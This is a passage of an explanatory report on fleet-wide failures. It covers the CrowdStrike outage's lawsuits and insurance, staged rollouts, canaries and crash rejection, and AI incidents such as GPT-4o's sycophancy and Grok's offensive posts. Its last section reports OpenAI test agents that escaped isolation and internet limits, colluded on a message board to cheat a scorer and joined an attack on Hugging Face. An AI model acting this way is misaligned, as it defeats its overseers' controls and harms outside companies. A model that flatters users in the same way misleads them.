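Cappelletti explains why insurance did not cover so many of the losses. Ordinary insurance against lost business usually pays only for losses caused by physical damage, such as from a fire. Cyber insurance policies vary, and some cover only deliberate attacks, so they did not apply to CrowdStrike's update, which was a mistake. Policies that did cover such a mistake typically excluded losses from the first 4 to 12 hours. Many large companies had also agreed to bear the first part of any loss themselves. United, for example, had up to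 $200 million of cover, but only for losses above $50 million.

Insurers coped easily with the CrowdStrike outage, which CyberCube said came nowhere near the kind of disaster for which leading insurers set money aside. Experts cited in Law360's *Microsoft Outage Could Trigger New Biz Interruption Disputes* said Microsoft's email outage of November 2026 could cost insurers up to $500 million. That is within the range of the early estimates for CrowdStrike, although nobody had to repair customers' computers one by one after the Microsoft outage.

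### The lawsuits against CrowdStrike

CrowdStrike offered customers about $60 million in credits, roughly 1% of Parametrix's estimate of the losses. Customers can't easily recover more because software contracts usually cap the supplier's liability, often at the price of the software. Cappelletti reports that CrowdStrike put its maximum liability to Delta at under $10 million, about 2% of what Delta says it lost.

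Delta is trying to get around this limit. It sued CrowdStrike in Georgia, and in May 2025 a state judge let it pursue most of its case, including a claim of gross negligence (extreme carelessness). Contract limits often don't apply to such claims, so Delta could recover much more if it proves this one. CrowdStrike has also sued Delta, and both cases were still pending in June 2026, AJC reported. Computer Weekly's *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage* reports that CrowdStrike and Microsoft both say Delta turned down their offers of help. If so, Delta may have caused part of its own loss by recovering slowly.

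CrowdStrike's shareholders have had less success. In January 2026, Robert Pitman, a federal judge in Texas, dismissed their suit, which claimed that the company had hidden its poor testing from investors. He found two of CrowdStrike's statements about federal security requirements questionable, but saw no strong sign that anyone had intended to defraud investors. He did not decide whether CrowdStrike had tested its software properly, and he allowed the shareholders to file an amended complaint.

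Airline passengers sued CrowdStrike for the cost of delayed and cancelled flights. Pitman dismissed this suit too, in June 2025, because the Airline Deregulation Act stops states from regulating airlines' prices, routes and services. He reasoned that the passengers' state-law claims would affect those services even though CrowdStrike is not an airline. According to Bloomberg Tax's *CrowdStrike Defeats Air Traveler Class Action Over Mass Outage*, he thought software suppliers facing such claims would probably charge airlines more. That is likely, but the higher prices would also pay for suppliers to take more care. Passengers now bear a cost they could not have prevented.

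The US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal on 20 May 2026. Its decision, *Del Rio v. CrowdStrike* (2026), consists of the word "affirmed" and a reference to a court rule, so it gives no reasoning that could guide other courts. In June the passengers asked the full court to rehear the case (Chiem, 2026, *Flyers Ask Full 5th Circ. To Rehear CrowdStrike IT Outage Suit*). In September one of them asked the US Supreme Court to take it (Curley, 2026, *Flyer Says Justices Must Hear CrowdStrike Tech-Outage Suit*). He argues that appeals courts increasingly disagree about how far the Airline Deregulation Act reaches. The Supreme Court accepts very few such requests, though a real disagreement between appeals courts improves the chances.

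### Delta's passengers and United's insurer

Passengers have also sued Delta, and that case was still pending in June 2026. The US Transportation Department opened an inquiry into how Delta treated them within days of the outage and closed it without a penalty in November 2025, but the decision became public only on 15 June 2026. The department said that passengers had received prompt refunds and adequate help. But The Straits Times' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown* (2026) points out that the department had also been withdrawing penalties against other airlines and reducing consumer protections. The decision is therefore weak evidence that Delta treated its passengers well.

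United is in a dispute with one of its insurers, Homesite, over $5 million. In July 2026 Homesite asked a federal court in Chicago to rule that it owed nothing, and United sued Homesite the next day. United says seven other insurers had already paid, including one that shared Homesite's layer of cover on identical terms.

Large companies often buy insurance in layers, each of which pays only after the loss has used up the one below. View from the Wing's *United Wants Insurance To Reimburse Miles And Vouchers From CrowdStrike Outage* explains that Homesite's layer is above United's own $50 million and another $45 million of insurance, so it starts to pay when the loss reaches $95 million. United's total of $113.7 million includes $20.4 million spent on hotels, meals, cash and travel credits for stranded passengers. Without that spending, the loss is $93.2 million, just below the point at which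 Homesite starts to pay.

United says the law required it to look after these passengers. Homesite replies that no law required the travel credits and air miles, which United had called "gestures of goodwill". They also disagree about money United has recovered from CrowdStrike or others. Homesite wants to subtract it from the loss before working out whether it has to pay under its layer, while United says this would misread a clause meant only to stop it from collecting the same money twice.

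Disputes like this can last much longer than the repairs. Southwest Airlines had a three-day computer failure in July 2016 and then fought its insurer Liberty over a $10 million layer of cover. In January 2026, a federal court in Texas ruled in Southwest's favour on important points but left open whether Liberty had acted in bad faith by refusing to pay, according to Mondaq's *Texas Federal Court Hands Cyber Policyholders Major Win* (2026).

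## Staged rollouts and canary releases, and what they miss

If CrowdStrike had sent its July file to 1% of the computers first and stopped when they failed, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. At roughly $635 each, the loss would have been $54 million instead of $5.4 billion. Engineers have long known how to release changes this way, and CrowdStrike already did so for new versions of its sensor.

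### From one machine to the whole fleet

Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of its guidance for engineers, describes a canary as an experiment. A small part of the service gets the change, and the rest keeps the old version as a control group. Engineers compare the two groups over the same period, so a busy Monday affects both alike. Comparing the whole service before and after a change is riskier, because traffic may have shifted for some other reason.

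Engineers have to measure the canary's error rate separately, because a failure that is obvious there can be hard to notice in the figures for the whole service. In Google's example, a new version fails on 20% of requests and the canary handles 5% of the traffic. The error rate for the whole service is then 0.20 × 0.05 = 1%, which could pass for ordinary trouble.

Google recommends watching at most perhaps a dozen measures during a canary release, starting with those that users would notice, such as failed requests and slow answers. Processor use is a poor choice because it can rise without affecting users. If the limits on these measures are too strict, the canary raises so many false alarms that staff start to ignore it or switch it off.

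Amazon's cloud business follows a longer sequence, which its engineer Clare Liguori described in a 2020 article that AWS (2021) sent to the American standards agency NIST. A typical change goes through these steps:

1. A colleague reviews the change, and automated tests run it on systems that no customer uses.
2. The deployment system installs it on "one box", often a single machine, which handles at most 10% of the requests in its area. The system then waits at least an hour.
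3. The change goes to the rest of a region with little traffic, one group of data centres at a time, followed by a wait of at least 12 hours.
4. It goes to a busy region, where customers are likely to use every part of the new code.
5. It goes to several regions at once, for example three, then up to twelve, then the remainder, with at least two to four hours between waves.

If an alarm goes off, the system automatically restores the previous version, often before the engineer on call has started investigating. A rollout takes four or five working days to reach every region.

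Amazon calls the wait after each stage of a rollout "bake time". It can require a minimum amount of use, such as 100 requests to a particular function, as well as a number of hours, because new code isn't tested while nobody is using it. The system also reverses a change if the number of requests suddenly drops to zero. That check matters for a fault like CrowdStrike's because a crashed computer sends no error messages, so the vendor has to notice which machines have stopped reporting.

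### How large a canary has to be

If each copy independently shows a defect with probability q, the chance that none of the n copies in a canary release shows it is (1 − q)ⁿ. The canary therefore reveals the defect with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

| Copies in the canary | Defect shows in 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
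| 30,000 | 95% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

If each copy has a probability q of showing a defect, then as a rule of thumb it takes about 3/q copies to have a 95% chance of seeing it. CrowdStrike's file crashed nearly every Windows computer that loaded it, so q was close to 1 and a single Windows test machine would have been enough. Testing on Macs would not have revealed the defect, however many were used.

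A canary can also include failures caused by the change that engineers don't distinguish from ordinary ones. Suppose one copy in 1,000 crashes on an ordinary day, and the change adds one crash per 10,000 copies. A canary of 30,000 copies would average 33 crashes a day instead of 30, but the daily number normally varies by five or six either way. The canary would need about 400,000 copies for the extra crashes to reach even twice the normal variation (40 extra crashes on top of 400, which vary by about 20).

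Missing a rare defect is tolerable up to a point. If a defect that affects one copy in 10,000 gets past the canary, it will crash about 850 machines in a fleet of 8.5 million, which is bad for their owners but is not a fleet-wide failure. The greater danger is that the proportion of copies affected can change. A defect may appear in no copies during the canary and in nearly all of them later, and a canary of any size would miss it.

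### Defects that wait

The Linux timer defect behind the 2012 leap-second failures is the clearest example of what staged rollouts miss. It had been in the kernel for about five years, which is longer than any company watches a change on a canary before releasing it widely. A canary could have caught the defect only if someone had set its clock forward to a leap second.

Staged releases also miss other defects, which appear only when the new code receives a particular input. CrowdStrike did release version 7.11 of its sensor in stages, but the defect went unnoticed because no file yet used the 21st field. Google released its quota check region by region in 2025 and missed a defect for the same reason, as no input had yet triggered it. The stockbroker Knight Capital also installed its new code on a few servers at a time, but no order used it until the market opened on 1 August 2012. Engineers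 can stage the use of new code as well as its installation with feature flags, which are settings that turn on the code for a few users at a time. AWS's *OPS06-BP03 Employ safe deployment strategies* includes feature flags in its list of methods.

A staged rollout can also miss faults that appear only under heavy traffic. Google warns that a release at a quiet time of day probably won't reveal them. Microsoft began installing its faulty email fix in July, but the combination of maintenance, diverted traffic and peak demand that exposed the fault did not occur until November.

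### Rare combinations of messages

AT&T's 114 switches ran the December update for about a month before the collapse of January 1990. In about 3,400 total days of switch operation, nobody noticed a failure. A canary release to five switches for a week would have covered only 35 days of operation, which would have been very unlikely to include the rare sequence of messages that triggered the defect.

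A small canary release can also miss failures that spread from one copy to another. In the earlier invented AT&T example, each recovering switch had a 2.25% chance of cutting off any other switch with the new software. With 20 updated switches, each recovery would cut off an average of 19 × 0.0225 = 0.43 others, so the failures would die out. The chain reaction could sustain itself only after about 45 switches had the update. Every stage before that might have passed, perhaps with one or two isolated failures, and the next would have made the network unstable without any change to the software.

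Google also notes that a canary can harm the control group if the two share a database or exchange messages. Both groups then get worse, and the comparison shows no difference. Google therefore advises checking each group against fixed limits as well.

### Harm that nobody counts

Canaries work best for failures that a machine can count, such as crashes and errors. In November 2025 the older version of Cloudflare's proxy read the oversized file without returning errors, but customers' sites turned away real visitors. A canary that counted only errors would have missed this. It would also have missed the fault in the pregnancy-screening program PathLAN in 2000, because the program's wrong answers looked like right ones. In 2025 a flawed update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model similarly did well on the company's tests.

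None of this explains the AT&T, leap second or CrowdStrike failures, which were obvious once they happened. Adding measures helps only if someone has thought of the harm beforehand, and Google's limit of about a dozen measures leaves little room for unlikely harms.

### The route around the stages

CrowdStrike's July content update went to everyone at once because the company staged rollouts of code but not of settings. CRN's *CrowdStrike Exec* reports that the company was sending out 10 to 12 such updates every day.

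Other companies had similar gaps. An article published by USENIX, a computing systems association, compares the outage with one in March 2023 at DataDog, which sells software for monitoring computers. An automatic security update reached DataDog's machines around the world within a short time and made many of them unavailable. DataDog seems to have left that update channel on through an oversight.

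According to Cloudflare (2026), its new software went first to employees' traffic and then to growing shares of customers, starting with those on free plans, and the system automatically reversed bad releases. Configuration changes skipped these stages and reached 90% of servers within seconds, which is how the November file spread. Cloudflare knew about this fast route and valued it. On 5 December 2025, less than three weeks after the November failure, another instant change broke 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for about 25 minutes.

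Fast release routes tend to carry changes that people consider harmless, so they often have the weakest checks. To avoid this, Amazon sends changes to settings through the same stages as code, with the same automatic rollback.

### Is there time to wait?

Security companies have a serious argument for releasing updates quickly. An attacker who has found a new method can use it on every computer that hasn't yet received the description of it, so staging the update leaves some computers exposed for longer. After the CrowdStrike outage, Clive Robinson, a reader of Bruce Schneier's security blog, pointed out that attackers can also study a security patch to learn which flaw it repairs, then attack the machines still waiting for it. He said the time from patch to attack could be as little as 20 minutes, but gave no source.

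According to the USENIX article, staging leaves customers exposed for longer, but severe faults generally show within minutes. A subtle slowdown may take many hours to catch, but a fault that stops every computer in the canary does not. Twelve updates a day leave two hours for each, enough for a short canary and a few rings. A staged rollout can also begin with the customers most likely to face the new attack.

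At 11 updates a day, CrowdStrike sends about 40,000 in ten years. If instant release led to one disaster like that of July 2024 in that time, the average cost would be roughly $135,000 per update ($5.4 billion ÷ 40,000). An hour's delay would therefore be worthwhile unless it let attackers do more than $135,000 of extra damage each time. Delaying some updates during a fast-moving attack might well do that much damage. Delaying most updates probably wouldn't, because Falcon has other ways to detect an intruder and few customers meet a brand-new technique in any given hour. The rate of one disaster in ten years is a guess, and nobody seems to have published the cost of the delay.

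Amazon shortens the waits for the exceptions but keeps the steps. Its most senior engineers review the change and its urgency, the team holds back other changes, and people watch the release as it goes out. Cloudflare's December outage is a good reason to keep at least a few minutes of staging. The company was hurrying to protect customers from a flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites, and the change took many of their sites down.

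### Why companies skip stages

Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan argue in *The CrowdStrike Outage and Market-Driven Brittleness* (Schneier on Security, 2024) that market incentives discourage staged rollouts. Releasing to 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone requires engineers to monitor each step and fix the problems they find. The company pays for that work every time, but customers and their customers bear most of the loss when an unstaged release goes wrong. They argue that an executive who weighs the expense of staging against the company's share of the loss will correctly decide to risk an unstaged release.

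The credits CrowdStrike has offered its customers so far are tiny compared with their losses. Schneier and Raghavan expected any fall in the company's share price to be temporary, and it was. The USENIX article adds that many organisations buy this kind of software to satisfy security rules. A customer who needs the product to pass an audit is less likely to leave over how the vendor releases its files.

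But incentives don't explain why CrowdStrike staged its code and not its settings files. If it had only wanted to save money, it could have skipped staging both. More likely, its staff thought of the files as data, which could not crash a computer, and four earlier releases had seemed to confirm this. In 2025, Google and Cloudflare each sent a setting to their whole network at once, even though both had excellent staging systems and had seen CrowdStrike's outage. Market pressure probably makes such gaps last longer, but it doesn't create all of them.

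Schneier and Raghavan also say that careful staging can take months for complex, critical software. That may be true of a new flight-control system, but a small settings file needs far less time, and staging it for an hour would have prevented nearly all of the damage.

They propose regulating the process by which companies test for failure, because a fixed list of tests would soon be out of date. They cite Netflix's Chaos Monkey, a tool that deliberately breaks parts of Netflix's service so that engineers learn to build systems that tolerate such failures. The USENIX article expresses more doubt about regulation, because compliance rules had helped put the same agent on so many computers.

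### The release rules adopted since 2024

CrowdStrike now treats its settings files much as it treats code. A new file goes to a canary and then to successively wider rings. After each step, CrowdStrike waits and checks for crashes, slow machines and sudden increases in false alarms, and it can withdraw the file before it reaches the next ring. SecurityWeek reported that Adam Meyers, a CrowdStrike vice president, described the new system to a US House subcommittee.

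Customers also have more control. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) says that they can set separate schedules for test machines, office computers and critical systems, or pin a group of computers to one version of the files. Pinning suits a hospital that fears another bad update more than a new attack. If pinning becomes popular, though, a release may be tested only by customers who volunteer to go first, and never on the kinds of equipment used by those who wait.

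In November 2024, Microsoft announced that security companies in its Virus Initiative, which helps them fit their products into Windows, would have to release all updates gradually, in rings, and monitor the results (Microsoft, 2024). The programme now also requires them to test how they respond to incidents. About 100 companies belong to it, according to Channel Dive. These requirements are close to the process rule that Schneier and Raghavan wanted, except that Microsoft sets them instead of a regulator. However, Microsoft's June 2025 announcement sets no minimum size for the first ring and no minimum wait between rings, so a company could satisfy the wording with very short stages.

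Cloudflare made the largest published set of changes in its Code Orange: Fail Small programme, completed in April 2026. It built a tool, Snapstone, that packages configuration changes and releases them gradually, with automatic rollback. It also divided some services into separate copies for different groups of customers, and now updates the free customers' copy first. In November, Cloudflare's own security systems had locked some engineers out of the tools they needed, so it prepared backup access to 18 important internal services for use during an outage, and more than 200 staff practised using it.

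There is little evidence that these measures work. CrowdStrike doesn't say in its anniversary post how many bad files its rings have stopped. Cloudflare says its system would now catch the November file after it had affected only a small percentage of traffic. This is plausible, but it is the company's own prediction. Davidovich and Chamley's *Canary analysis* reports an estimate from the navigation company Waze that canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents, including most of those that users would notice. This is a useful gain, but it leaves three quarters of the incidents to other defences.

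An outage on 20 February 2026 tested part of Cloudflare's approach while the programme was still under way. Some customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses, and Cloudflare announces these blocks to other networks so that traffic can reach them. Tuber and Trumic (2026) explain in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* that a new cleanup task was supposed to retrieve only the blocks awaiting deletion from a database. Its query left the relevant value empty, so the database returned every block, and the task began deleting them all.

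The new task withdrew about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks in 50 minutes before an engineer shut it down. At that pace, withdrawing them all would have taken more than three hours, so working through the list gradually spared about three quarters of them. But the task was part of the safety programme, written to replace a risky manual process. And it was not a staged rollout in the full sense, because nothing checked the results of the first few deletions before it continued. Tuber and Trumic say Cloudflare will add a circuit breaker that halts withdrawals when they happen too fast or too widely. A breaker set to trip at 50 blocks would have stopped the withdrawals after about two minutes.

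Companies could provide much better evidence about staged rollouts by publishing how many changes they stop at each stage and how many faults they find only after the final stage. Vendors usually don't disclose the bad files they stop at the 1% stage, so outsiders learn mainly about the ones that get through.

### Crash rejection

A fleet can also protect itself after a bad file has arrived. According to the USENIX article, Akamai, which delivers web pages and video for other companies, had a problem like CrowdStrike's about twenty years earlier and solved it with a technique it called crash rejection. The software refuses a new file that has already crashed it.

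In a simple version, the program writes a note to disk before it opens a new file, recording that the file is being tested. If the program runs normally for a set time, it marks the file as good. If it crashes first, it finds the note when it restarts, skips the file and goes back to the last good one. The note has to be on the disk before the program reads the file, because a crash wipes the memory.

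With crash rejection, each affected computer would still have crashed once on 19 July 2024, but it would then have restarted with the previous file, and almost nobody would have needed safe mode or a recovery key. Staging reduces the number of copies that fail, but slow repairs caused so much of the cost that crash rejection might have saved nearly as much by shortening each recovery.

It is hard to decide how long the trial should last. CrowdStrike's sensor crashed at the next relevant notification from Windows, so the trial would have had to last until one arrived. A file that causes trouble only a week later would already have been accepted as good. The program may also reject a good file if something unrelated crashes the computer during the trial. An attacker who can crash the machine could exploit this to make a security product discard its newest descriptions. The program should therefore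 report each rejection to the vendor and perhaps try the file again later.

CrowdStrike's sensor now detects when a computer keeps crashing and restarting, and switches to its own safe mode. Cloudflare's safeguard acts earlier. If its software can't read a new file, it keeps the old one or, if there is none, lets traffic through without the feature that needed the file. This would have dealt with the oversized file of November 2025, but not a readable file whose contents were wrong. McAfee's bad rule of 2010 would have passed both kinds of check.

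## AI systems that have already failed across a fleet

Some fleet-wide AI failures have been outages of hosted models, as described earlier. In several others, the models kept running but started giving bad answers, which a check for crashes can't catch. These failures can reach many people because a few developers supply most of the models in use. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of deployments that depend on three developers at over 80%.

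### Flattery from GPT-4o, April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, with a new version. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users that spring, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version's replies were sycophantic, meaning they matched what users wanted to hear. They flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

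OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the model's flattery to its training. The model writes answers, several "reward signals" score them, and training adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. For this version, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. That signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this change and several others, each of which had looked good by itself, had together weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check.

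OpenAI then tested the new version much as a careful software company would. The results of its automated tests of skill and behaviour were generally good. It also ran what was effectively a canary release, giving the model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of people who still had the old one. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests required before a launch measured sycophancy, and the company went ahead because the users seemed to like the model. It later called this the wrong decision.

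A larger canary trial would not have helped, because the trial measured whether users liked the answers, and the defect made the answers more likeable. A trial with a million users would only have made OpenAI more confident. CrowdStrike's validator had a similar weakness, because it checked the file against the same wrong number that the analysts had used to write it. In both cases, the test depended on the same assumption as the thing it tested. OpenAI's expert testers did not make that assumption, and only they noticed anything wrong.

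By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see from early use and users' feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model in every conversation, and this quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began a rollback to the earlier weights, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. The failure lasted about five days, from the start of the release to the end of the rollback.

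Willison (2025), a programmer, thought OpenAI's account read like a good outage report, except that the incident was a "personality bug". The defect spread much as the one in the CrowdStrike outage did, because one company sent one change to every copy. The harm was less similar, since no computers stopped working and the severity for each person depended on what they had asked. A person who wanted help with a spreadsheet may have noticed only a compliment, while someone considering a rash decision may have received encouragement.

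### Old instructions return at xAI, July 2025

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions in public on the social network X when users tag its account. On 8 July 2025 it praised Adolf Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".

xAI blamed an update made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time the night before. According to its statement, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes, the update changed code that ran before a post reached the model and unexpectedly brought back a set of obsolete instructions about how to interpret users' posts. The update was live for 16 hours. xAI then disabled the bot, removed the old code and published the new instructions.

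Knight Capital had lost $460 million in a very similar way, when a new release reactivated a function the company had stopped using nine years before. Both companies had left something obsolete in their systems that a later change could switch on. Knight had to work out which of its servers was malfunctioning, but xAI could just turn the bot off.

Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, pointed instead to xAI's update of Grok's published instructions over the 4 July weekend, which told it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. Czopek wrote this two days after the posts, before xAI had given its full explanation. The two accounts are compatible, because both sets of instructions could have pushed the model the same way. xAI's engineers could examine the code, which favours their account, but outsiders can't check it.

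KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes xAI as saying that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". This is right in that the weights had not changed, so other products using the same model should have behaved normally. But the effect of instructions in ordinary English depends on what the model has learned, and Czopek thought Grok's training probably contributed to the posts too. Another model given the same instructions might have produced nothing worse than a few rude jokes. This dependence also makes a change to the instructions hard to check in advance, except by running the model on many real posts and reading the output.

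### Three faults at Anthropic, August and September 2025

Anthropic's Claude models got worse in the summer of 2025 because of three separate defects in the systems that run them, according to the company's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). The models' weights and instructions were not at fault.

| Fault | When | Which answers suffered | How Anthropic undid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | 5 August to mid-September | 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first, 16% in the worst hour | Corrected the routing |
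| A wrong setting produced stray characters | 25 August to 2 September | Some from Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Reversed the setting |
| The software sometimes discarded the likeliest next word | Late August to 4 September, or 12 September for one model | Some from Haiku 3.5, and possibly from Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Reversed the change, then replaced the method |

Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, made by Amazon, Nvidia and Google. The second and third faults occurred only on Google's chips, called TPUs, and only in Anthropic's own service, so customers who reached Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud were unaffected by either. The first fault did not depend on the type of chip. It harmed only requests that went to the wrong servers, but once a user's request had gone to a wrong server, the next was likely to go there too.

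The third fault had been hidden for months. A language model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and choosing at random among the likely ones. On TPUs, Anthropic used a fast approximate method to find the likeliest tokens, and this method returned completely wrong results for certain combinations of model and workload. A workaround that Anthropic had added in December 2024 for a different problem happened to mask the fault. In August 2025, its engineers fixed what they believed was the original problem and removed the workaround, which exposed the fault in the approximate method.

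Even then, the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The fault appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated details, such as whether the engineers had turned on debugging tools. It fits Avižienis and colleagues' term "elusive fault", and as such faults usually do, it affected scattered answers rather than all of them at once.

A fault that affects few requests can still affect many users. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, while the first fault was active had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted independently, someone who sends 45 has a 1 − 0.992⁴⁵ = 30% chance of having at least one misrouted. An agent that makes 100 requests to finish one task has a 55% chance.

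Anthropic used canaries and automated tests, but they missed all three faults, partly because Claude often reaches the right answer despite an isolated mistake. Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish these complaints from the usual ones, and it did not open an investigation until late that month. Its privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

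The variety of hardware therefore kept two of the faults away from much of the fleet, as engineers would hope. But it also meant that some users had trouble while others had none, and that symptoms differed between platforms, so the reports did not point to any single cause. If every answer had turned to nonsense on 25 August, Anthropic would surely have found the problem that afternoon. These faults were not a simultaneous failure like the CrowdStrike outage, since people had weeks to step in. They were delayed because they didn't recognise a common defect, as after the first 737 MAX crash.

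### Robotaxis at dark traffic lights, December 2025

In December 2025, Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, had more than 800 cars in the San Francisco Bay Area (Jacobs, *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*). On 20 December, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many of the cars stopped in the road.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car sends a request to a person at a remote centre to confirm its interpretation of the situation, and waits for the reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up and the replies came late.

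Long waits don't require much extra demand. In an invented example, the remote staff can answer ten requests a minute and normally receive five. If a power cut raises that to 15, the queue grows by five a minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to join the queue will sit at its junction for half an hour.

Fast Company reviewed hundreds of pages of city records, and GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли* relays the results. Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or longer almost 1,600 times that day, or about once for every four or five dark signals they crossed. People had to move about 60 of the cars by hand. One car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and spent nearly three hours on the line.

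At the mayor's demand, Waymo suspended the service, told the cars to pull over, and brought them back to its depots in waves. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that the service resumed a day later. Waymo also began sending every car an update with information about power cuts, so that the cars would hesitate less at dark junctions.

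Each car did roughly what its designers intended, and none had a software crash or a false sensor reading. The requests for confirmation were a precaution from when the fleet was small, and Waymo says they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time they caused trouble because many copies met the same situation in the same hour and all sent requests to one group of people. The large cloud outages led to similar overloads, except that here the overloaded service was a group of people. As in AT&T's 1990 failure, a measure meant to keep the system safe helped to jam it. Cyprus Mail quotes Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the American road-safety regulator, as saying that the government should make sure companies have backup remote staff for such emergencies.

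### Other robotaxi fleets in 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 driverless taxis run by the Chinese internet company Baidu stopped on the roads of Wuhan. The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) calls it the first mass shutdown of robotaxis reported in China. Some cars stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, and passengers were afraid to get out. Gioino (2026) reports that some were stuck for up to two hours. Caixin Global (2026) adds that there were minor collisions, but police said nobody was hurt.

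The police blamed a "system malfunction" without elaborating. In *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026), Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, says the cars more likely lost contact with Baidu's central computers than suffered a fault in their driving software. One car also played a recorded message about a "network issue", though a screen in another showed a message about a driving system malfunction. If Zhu is right, this was mainly a central outage. The cars did share one weakness, though: they stopped where they were instead of pulling over first.

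Waymo had several smaller incidents that year in which cars failed together. After the fireworks on 4 July, dozens got stuck in heavy traffic near San Francisco's Presidio, and The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* reports that some ran out of power and needed towing. The traffic explains most of that. An incident on 5 November looks more like a shared defect. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that three Waymo cars drove into the same construction zone on a California freeway, and that similar incidents had occurred in May. Nobody was hurt. On 6 November a Waymo car tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. The state barred the cars from its freeways the following week, and Waymo stopped freeway rides for customers in every city where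 it offered them. The ban came nearly six months after the May incidents, a longer delay than the 4½ months between the first 737 MAX crash and the American grounding.

Flooded streets have been harder to deal with. In May, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles and sent out a software update after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. Another car later drove into a flooded street in Atlanta, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). On 18 November, a record storm stranded at least five cars in San Francisco, as Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) reports, although Waymo had already reduced the number on the road. Waymo can update every car, but that only helps if the update works, and recognising dangerous water is a much vaguer task than checking the length of a list.

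Storms can be forecast, so operators can stop a fleet before one arrives. Waymo paused its Bay Area service on 23 November before the next storm, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). Owners of machines with a date defect can also switch them off before the date that triggers it.

### Agents that joined an attack, July 2026

During a cybersecurity test at OpenAI in July 2026, about 700 AI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No one had directed them to. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone and without internet access, but the agents found ways around both restrictions.

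*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt 2026) summarises the findings of METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board to help one another cheat on the test. The attack grew out of this cheating. The most common reason agents gave for joining it was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

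Most of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model. GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. The agents also had similar problems to solve. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. OpenAI also found that attempts to get around the rules had become more common during one of the training runs used to produce the research model, and that the training had rewarded them.

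So far this looks like a replicated failure. The copies shared a learned tendency to cheat, and a task that seemed impossible triggered it, somewhat as a false sensor reading triggered the flaw in MCAS. But the agents also influenced one another by passing on discoveries, dividing up the work and adopting one another's goals. In one case, an agent recognised that it should not do unauthorised harm to a real company and paused. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline.

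Messages also spread the failure at AT&T in 1990, but those messages knocked out the switches that received them, whereas the agents kept working and became more capable by pooling what they knew. It is hard to say how many agents would have attacked Hugging Face without the board. OpenAI could find out by running the same tasks many times with all contact between agents blocked and counting how many still tried something similar.

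One incident suggests that removing the messages does not keep the problem from recurring. OpenAI's security staff rebuilt the affected system in early July for other reasons, which wiped out an earlier message board. After the tests resumed, a stuck agent started a new board on 8 July, and more than 50 agents posted on it within a few hours. Restarting AT&T's switches had likewise cleared the damaged data but left the defect in place.

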